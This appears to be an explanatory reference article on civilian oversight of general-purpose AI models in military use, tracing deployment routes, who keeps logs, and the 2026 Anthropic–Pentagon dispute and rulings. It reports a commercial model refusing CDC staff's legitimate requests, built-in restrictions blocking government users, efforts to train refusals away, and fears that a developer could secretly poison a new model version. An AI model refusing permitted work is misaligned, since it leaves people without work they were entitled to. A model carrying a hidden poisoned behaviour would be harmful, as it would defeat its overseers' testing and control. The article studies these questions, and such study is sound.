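# Civilian safety oversight of general-purpose AI models used in military applications

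## How general-purpose AI models reach the armed forces, and who oversees them

General-purpose AI models, such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, are programs trained on very large collections of text, and often images and code, to carry out a wide range of tasks. The public uses them to write, translate, look things up and program. Since about 2023, armed forces have been putting the same models, or closely related ones, on their own networks, where staff use them for paperwork, intelligence analysis and planning operations, including choosing targets. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States.

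Civilian safety oversight means testing, rules, reporting and investigation by bodies outside the military chain of command, such as regulators, safety institutes, legislatures and courts. Some of these bodies already examine general-purpose models before public release. Whether they can also oversee military use of the models depends a good deal on technical details, such as whose servers a model runs on and who keeps the logs.

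### What sets these models apart from other military software

Most military software does one job. For example, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025) began Project Maven in 2017 as image-recognition software that picked out objects in drone video. Such software is fairly straightforward to test, because testers can run it on footage that people have already labelled and count the misses and false alarms.

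A general-purpose model has no fixed job to test. It is built around a large language model, defined in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2026) as an algorithm "trained on massive datasets to identify patterns and associations in language". The same model can summarise an intercepted conversation, draft a supply order or write code. With access to other software, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without fresh instructions. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of it, so testers write a sample of prompts (the questions and instructions a user types) that resemble real work, and compare the model's answers with those of people. A good score on such a sample is weaker evidence than a good score for the drone-video program, because the next user may ask for something the testers never thought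 of.

Training largely determines what a model will and won't do. After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Fine-tuning can improve a model's grasp of military vocabulary or make it refuse certain requests. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains it not to help anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Such training can lead a model to refuse people who have a good reason to ask. In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial Claude ran into refusals, which Anthropic then worked with its partners to fix, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Developers can also train refusals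 away, and military customers want them to. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Pentagon documents include a request to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a system that would rarely refuse.

A decision-support system sorts information and recommends actions, but a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described an autonomous case in which Claude would identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. The Maven Smart System, the targeting and planning platform to which the Pentagon has connected general-purpose models, is a decision-support system. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation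 after a few seconds, with no means of checking it, has still formally made the decision.

### From developer to soldier

Supplying a general-purpose model to the armed forces usually involves four parties. The developer trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs it in data centres that the government has approved for sensitive work. An integrator builds the user-facing application and connects the model to military data. The best-known integrator is Palantir, the data-analysis company behind the Maven Smart System. The fourth party is the military user.

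One company can fill two of these roles. Gemini runs on Google's own cloud, so Google is both developer and host. A developer may also have no direct contract with the people using its model. Claude reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and it was those partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, the company's written rules on what customers may do.

### Three routes

The route open to the most people is GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened on 9 December 2025 to some 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Google Cloud supplied the first model, Gemini (Google Cloud, 2025). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data.

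Use has grown quickly, but the official figures conflict. On 22 September 2026, a deputy undersecretary said 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so either the officials were counting different things or one of the figures was out of date.

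Most of the known work on the portal is office work: award citations, memos, performance reviews, and standing procedures. OpenAI and Pentagon officials don't want OpenAI's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). This is a preference they voiced in background talks, not a technical barrier, and it is hard to say what counts as office work. Soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) wondered whether they should use the portal to write risk assessments for a rifle range or weather analyses for drone flights, and who would be to blame if the output contained an error.

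The portal keeps users' chat histories, CDO Magazine (2026) reported. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the data will stay inside the government environment and will not be used to train its public models. That promise does not cover who inside the Pentagon or its contractors may read what a soldier typed, and several of the soldiers who spoke to DefenseScoop did not know.

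Updating a model on the portal requires both the developer and the Pentagon. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. For ChatGPT, this work lasted from February to the end of August 2026. The Pentagon can remove a model from the portal at any time. Google hosts Gemini, so it presumably has the technical means to stop the model too, whether or not its contract allows it to.

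The second route is a copy of the model on a classified network, cut off from the public internet. The fullest account of this route concerns Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, and it is public only because Anthropic sued after its break with the Pentagon in early 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot stop an answer. To update the model, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The usage policy is therefore only a contract term, which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

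These facts come largely from Anthropic's own evidence. The government had every reason to contest that evidence, but the judge found that it had offered nothing in rebuttal. The developer does control the model's character before delivery. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, ruling a month later under a different statute, gave weight to the fact that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

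The customer can stop using a model for classified work, but the switch can take months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief told reporters about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models roughly six months after the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says that its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates. These include classifiers, smaller programs that flag forbidden uses, which the company can update. It also says that security-cleared OpenAI staff stay "in the loop". If this is accurate, OpenAI has a view of military use that Anthropic never had, and could tighten its safeguards without retraining the model. OpenAI also argues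 that a cloud-only model cannot drive a fully autonomous weapon, because the model would have to run on the weapon itself. Even if this is right, a model in a data centre can still rank targets for a person to approve. Outsiders have little to check the company's description against. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a news outlet, sued to obtain. Many were heavily redacted, and the only classified-network contract among them was OpenAI's, because the government had yet to hand over those of the other companies.

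The third and simplest route is open weights. Several Chinese companies and Meta, which makes Llama, publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. An army can then run the model offline on its own machines, where the developer sees no prompts and may not know that the army is using it. The army can also fine-tune the model, including to remove refusals. Nobody can force it to install a newer version or recall an old one. A licence may forbid military use, but it restrains only users who are concerned about being sued. Llama's licence forbade military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national-security agencies.

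### One question, followed through the chain

Suppose an intelligence analyst on a classified network types a question into an integrator's application that uses a model like Claude Gov: "Which of these forty reports mention trucks at the northern depot, and on which days was traffic unusual?" The records each party actually keeps are mostly secret, but we can work out what each could record from its place in the chain.

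- The integrator's application could log the analyst's identity, the time, the question and the answer. It could also log what the analyst never sees: the standing instructions that the application adds to the question, the documents it fetches, and the version of the model that replied.
- The cloud host could log when the request came, how long it was and how much computing it took. It could keep the text as well, if its contract and the encryption allow.
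- The monitoring program could store a risk score for the prompt. The model itself keeps nothing, since its weights do not change with use.
- The developer, in Anthropic's position, receives nothing unless the Pentagon chooses to pass on a complaint. In OpenAI's, the company's classifiers would process the question, and cleared staff might see some trace of it.
- The analyst's command could keep all of the above, along with the report the analyst went on to write, any check made against the original documents, and whatever the commander did next.

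Only the command can connect the model's answer to a strike. If the analyst had run downloaded weights on a local machine, the command would also be the only party with any record.

### The civilian overseers and their tools

Three civilian bodies are mentioned most often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, which founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, dates from 2023. Both developed as testing bodies rather than regulators, and they examine new models by agreement with the developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines, though the Act exempts systems used only for military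 purposes.

Civilian overseers mainly use tests before release, incident reports and audits. In the tests, evaluators get early access to a model and try, for example, to get it to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An incident report is a notice to the authority that something has gone seriously wrong, and the AI Act requires one from developers of the most capable models. In an audit, outsiders check an organisation's records to see whether it follows its rules.

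All of these tools apply mainly to the developer, which often knows the least about military use. An evaluator can learn something about the military version of ChatGPT by testing the commercial one, but engineers built the version on GenAI.mil separately, and the Pentagon's own agencies vetted it. A developer that cannot read prompts may not hear of an incident and so cannot report it. An auditor would need the logs, which the armed forces and their contractors hold. So far, lawsuits have revealed more about military use than the safety institutes have, including the best evidence on both Claude Gov and the OpenAI contract.

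### From Project Maven to the contracts of July 2025

Google set the first well-known limit on military use of AI, under pressure from its staff. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir.

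In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study where it could safely use general-purpose models. Meanwhile, the military services tried their own chatbots, including NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. Developers loosened their rules over the same period. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Google gave up its pledge on weapons in February 2025. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the March 2026 *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

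Only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, according to the deputy undersecretary. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the announcement did not specify the missions. The contract papers, which Biddle later described, were more specific and required the companies to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. When the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, the company's usage policy for Pentagon work already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

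## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy caused no open dispute until the fall of 2025. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no security concern about the company as a supplier. Then the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

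Within months, the Pentagon had excluded Claude from its systems as a national-security risk. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different statutes, one in Anthropic's favor and the other against it.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The term prevents a supplier from forbidding any use that the law permits. Anthropic's two exceptions now conflicted with a department-wide rule, which presumably left the Pentagon's negotiators less room to compromise.

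Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been exchanging emails and draft contract language since December with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the exception for lethal autonomous warfare by writing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He defended the surveillance exception by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the objection about weapons, but not the one about outdated law. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

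Michael later cited two episodes from this period as reasons for distrust. One was a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role" in military decisions, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond its usage policy.

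In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

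Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that the model was insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from defense systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

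Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The designation and the removal of Claude

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude for payroll.

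Michael afterwards wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close here".

On 5 March (6 March according to Bot Mutiny), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. The order also applied to the Pentagon's contracts with defense companies.

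Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made one designation under title 10, section 3252 of the US Code and another under title 41, section 4713, and that different courts review them. The company told the California court that the government's measures could cost it half to all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

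The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial ties. On 8 April the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so its removal went ahead.

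In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models and expected to finish by October, close to its own deadline. The changeover suggests that one developer's refusal can delay military work for months but can't prevent it while other developers are willing to sell.

The government continued some dealings with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

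### "An adversary" and "any person"

Both statutes let the head of the Pentagon exclude a supplier on national-security grounds and require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. They differ in whom they cover and what a supplier might do.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defense authorization act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
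| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
| Notice to the supplier | None under the statute itself, but the Pentagon must explain its reasons to Congress | Before the decision, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies delay |
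| Court that reviews it | Federal district courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it worried that enemies could use the global supply chain to put counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". An American company that negotiates openly over a contract does not fit that description well.

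Anthropic loses this argument under section 4713 because a company is a "person" in law. The dispute then depends on whether training Claude to refuse certain requests counts as manipulating the product so as to "deny" its function. If it does, the statute applies, no matter how open the company is about it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at open positions on contract terms. Michael had argued in a memo that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the statute's definition. Lin thought this reading would let the Pentagon designate any supplier it found arrogant or difficult to trust.

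The government's account of the danger had also changed. In the memo, and again in a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer, the government had conceded that Anthropic's live access was not its "true concern" and that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Nothing in the record showed why those tests would be inadequate.

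The Pentagon also failed to follow procedure. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute requires it. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

The broadest part of the ruling concerns the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company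 behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered no consequences until it rejected a contract term. Lin pointed out that the restrictions were also old and that the Pentagon had worked with them for two years. Supply-chain concerns first appeared in the record after the argument became public. The government had also said in a filing that it worried about secret changes regardless of its contractual rights, which Lin took as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic.

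Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had live access to Claude. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with the company. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

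Most outside parties that filed briefs in the D.C. case supported Anthropic, including employees of OpenAI and Google and a group of retired senior officers. The exception was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy Claude but a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

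The government's better argument concerned subcontractors. The Pentagon can stop buying Claude directly and still receive it inside another company's product. It said its ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately address this. Lin noted that Michael did not raise the problem in his memo and that existing rules restrict the use of debarred subcontractors.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit heard the section 4713 case on 19 May. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas raised an issue other than the insults and the alleged kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as telling Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable."

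On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic has no kill switch, but the court did not consider that decisive. The judges wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one in training.

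This evidence is fairly thin. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, involved the commercial Claude, not the version for national-security users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the Pentagon's use of Claude in the operation. But section 4713 requires only a "risk", and courts usually defer to the government on how serious a national-security risk is.

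The point about future versions is stronger, because tests before installation can't rule out an unexpected refusal in the field. But this is true of every developer's model, so it explains why the Pentagon might worry about general-purpose models, but not why it should exclude only Anthropic's. Anthropic differed from the other developers in refusing to sign.

The lawyers also disagreed about the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude. The majority replied that Hegseth was entitled to "a clean break" and did not have to conduct a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor. It also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded,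 and on 3 June Hegseth had refused to reconsider, so the judges concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

The D.C. Circuit considered much the same events as Lin but reached the opposite conclusion on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the relevant passage of the opinion. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded Anthropic only after the company rejected the term. The majority therefore found that the refusal, not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

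The timing can't really settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism of the Pentagon, and the government acted the next day. Michael's memo also complained about both the contract terms and the press coverage. The courts may also have disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and an order to contractors to cut all ties, and a failed negotiation over military terms does not explain measures that broad. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which a failed negotiation explains much better.

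The two rulings do not conflict in how they interpret the statutes. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Courthouse News. She based her dissent on the word "manipulate" in section 4713, which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in a list. Henderson argued that the word takes its meaning from those terms, and so covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. Bot Mutiny quotes the dissent as saying that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

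Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk being designated a national-security threat itself. She did not reach the free-speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

The majority can reasonably reply that Congress already had the words "adversary" and "subvert" from section 3252 and chose broader ones in 2018. But the broad reading has no obvious limit. A software company whose licence expires unless renewed has also designed its product to "deny" its function in some circumstances, and nobody would call that a threat to national security. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind.

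### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calls the ruling troubling and warns that it creates uncertainty for contractors.

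A week later, 17 former national-security officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026), they called the stated security grounds a pretext because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also argued that the Pentagon has not explained why it needs the capacity for mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully use it. Neither court based its reasoning on this point.

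The officials stressed that only the D.C. Circuit can review section 4713 designations, so the panel's decision governs every defense contractor in the country. The Supreme Court could still take the case.

As of 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. In California, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, so neither ruling is likely to be final.

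### What a supplier may now refuse

A developer may still write limits into its contracts, train them into its models and defend them in public, and neither court said otherwise. The courts also did not say that the Pentagon has to buy a product with limits, and Anthropic never claimed that it does.

The rulings differ over what the Pentagon may do beyond declining to buy from a developer. The D.C. Circuit's decision allows it to treat a developer's built-in restrictions, together with the developer's refusal of "any lawful use", as a supply-chain risk, and then to bar the developer from Pentagon contracts and from subcontracted work on them. Under Lin's decision, the Pentagon may not use section 3252 to label an openly negotiating company an adversary. It also may not order contractors to end all dealings with the company, or have civilian agencies drop the company as punishment for its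 speech.

The D.C. Circuit's decision probably matters more to a developer deciding whether to insist on a limit. The Pentagon can use section 4713 whenever section 3252 is too narrow, so a developer that insists risks losing the whole US defense market, not just one contract. A company with large civilian sales may be able to afford that, but one that depends on military customers probably can't.

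The courts did not decide whether the government could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. They also did not decide whether Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, or which kinds of AI-assisted surveillance are lawful. It therefore remains unclear what an "any lawful use" term would permit in surveillance, one of the two areas Anthropic was worried about.

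It is also unclear what happens to a developer that signs the term but keeps technical safeguards. The majority relied on both Anthropic's refusal to sign and the restrictions in Claude, and did not say whether the restrictions would have been enough on their own. OpenAI says it operates such safeguards on its classified service. The Pentagon has accepted that arrangement for now, but the majority's definition of "manipulate" appears broad enough to cover OpenAI's safeguards too.

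## The view that armed forces should be free to make any lawful use

The "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused reflects the view that Congress, the president and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no additional say. Its main advocates are the two officials who enforced it, Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael. Both accept limits on military AI. "We want guardrails," Michael said in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), but he wanted them "tuned for military applications". In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth defined responsible AI as AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". The view therefore depends on those laws and the Pentagon's own rules being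 adequate.

### The case for it

Michael's main argument is that a company that adds its own rules is making policy that nobody elected it to make. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters. Voters who dislike how a president fights a war can elect someone else, and Congress can cut off the money, but neither can remove Amodei. This should worry even people who like Anthropic's two limits, because another supplier could use the same power to impose limits they hate, such as refusing to help defend an ally.

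An essay in Small Wars Journal argues that Anthropic can't "credibly claim moral authority" over military uses while speeding up the job losses it has predicted. That may be a reason to doubt Anthropic's motives, but it is irrelevant to whether the limits are sensible.

Michael also argues that a commander must be able to rely on the tool. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) summarises a March episode of the All-In podcast in which he recalled his alarm after the Maduro raid, when Claude was the only model cleared for classified work. He asked what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next operation and "we left our people at risk". President Trump turned this worry into policy in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that troops depend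 on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

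The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar concern when it upheld Claude's exclusion. But a contract term can't make a model reliable, since even an unrestricted model can crash or misread a report. Michael's other remedy, buying from several suppliers, probably does more for reliability. It also weakens the case for forcing one set of terms on all of them, because if one model refuses, the commander can use another. Michael still wants "the same exact terms" for every supplier, which makes some sense, since an officer who switches models mid-operation shouldn't have to remember four sets of rules.

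Michael's best argument is that the Pentagon can't foresee every use of AI it will need. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work, he found 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on planning strikes. He then asked the company about cases its rules might forbid. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base while its troops sleep, and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to act. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception for the drones but said only "maybe" for the missiles, with a call required each time. Michael replied that he couldn't "know every exception for a three-million-person department". Anthropic calls his account of its response "patently false".

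He is right that any fixed list of bans will eventually forbid something almost everybody would want. But both of his examples involve defence against incoming machines, and the two sides could have written one exception for all such defence. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has an exception of this kind, which lets supervised systems defend bases and ships against sudden attacks without the special approval that other autonomous weapons need.

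The comparison with other weapons makers is also only partly convincing. A company that sells the Pentagon a missile does not choose the target, and Michael sees no reason why a company should sell it AI and then forbid "Department of War things". But missile makers do specify the conditions in which their missiles work, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is largely a similar warning, since he says Claude isn't reliable enough for them. However, an air force can usually overrule a manufacturer's warning, while Anthropic wanted its limit in the contract.

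Another argument for this view is competition with rivals. Hegseth said at SpaceX that America's potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race". The Republic reported that Michael has said he needs a "reliable, steady partner" on autonomy, as the military tries to keep up with countries like China in drone swarms and underwater vehicles. A speaker at a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) put China six to twelve months behind in AI. With a lead that short, a few months' delay could matter. But this argument is about weapons, and competition with China over drones does not justify letting the Pentagon compile files on Americans.

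### The checks on a new weapon

Supporters of this view say that a supplier's limits are unnecessary because the military already has its own, for example on drones whose onboard software finds and attacks enemy vehicles without human approval.

Military lawyers review the legality of a weapon before the Pentagon buys it. They ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military target.

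Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, adds a policy review. A weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. A working group advises them, including on whether a weapon needs senior approval. DefenseScoop (2023) lists the group's members as officials from policy, acquisition, research, AI and testing, along with the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's lawyers. People must be able to step in if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies.

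Ordinary troops then use the drone under realistic conditions in operational tests. In 1983, Congress created an independent office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, so that a weapon's builders would not be the ones judging it.

Once the drone is in service, the law of armed conflict requires whoever orders an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Using software does not relieve the commander of these duties. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command".

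If something goes wrong, the Pentagon's inspector general can investigate. Congressional committees can call witnesses, demand reports and withhold money.

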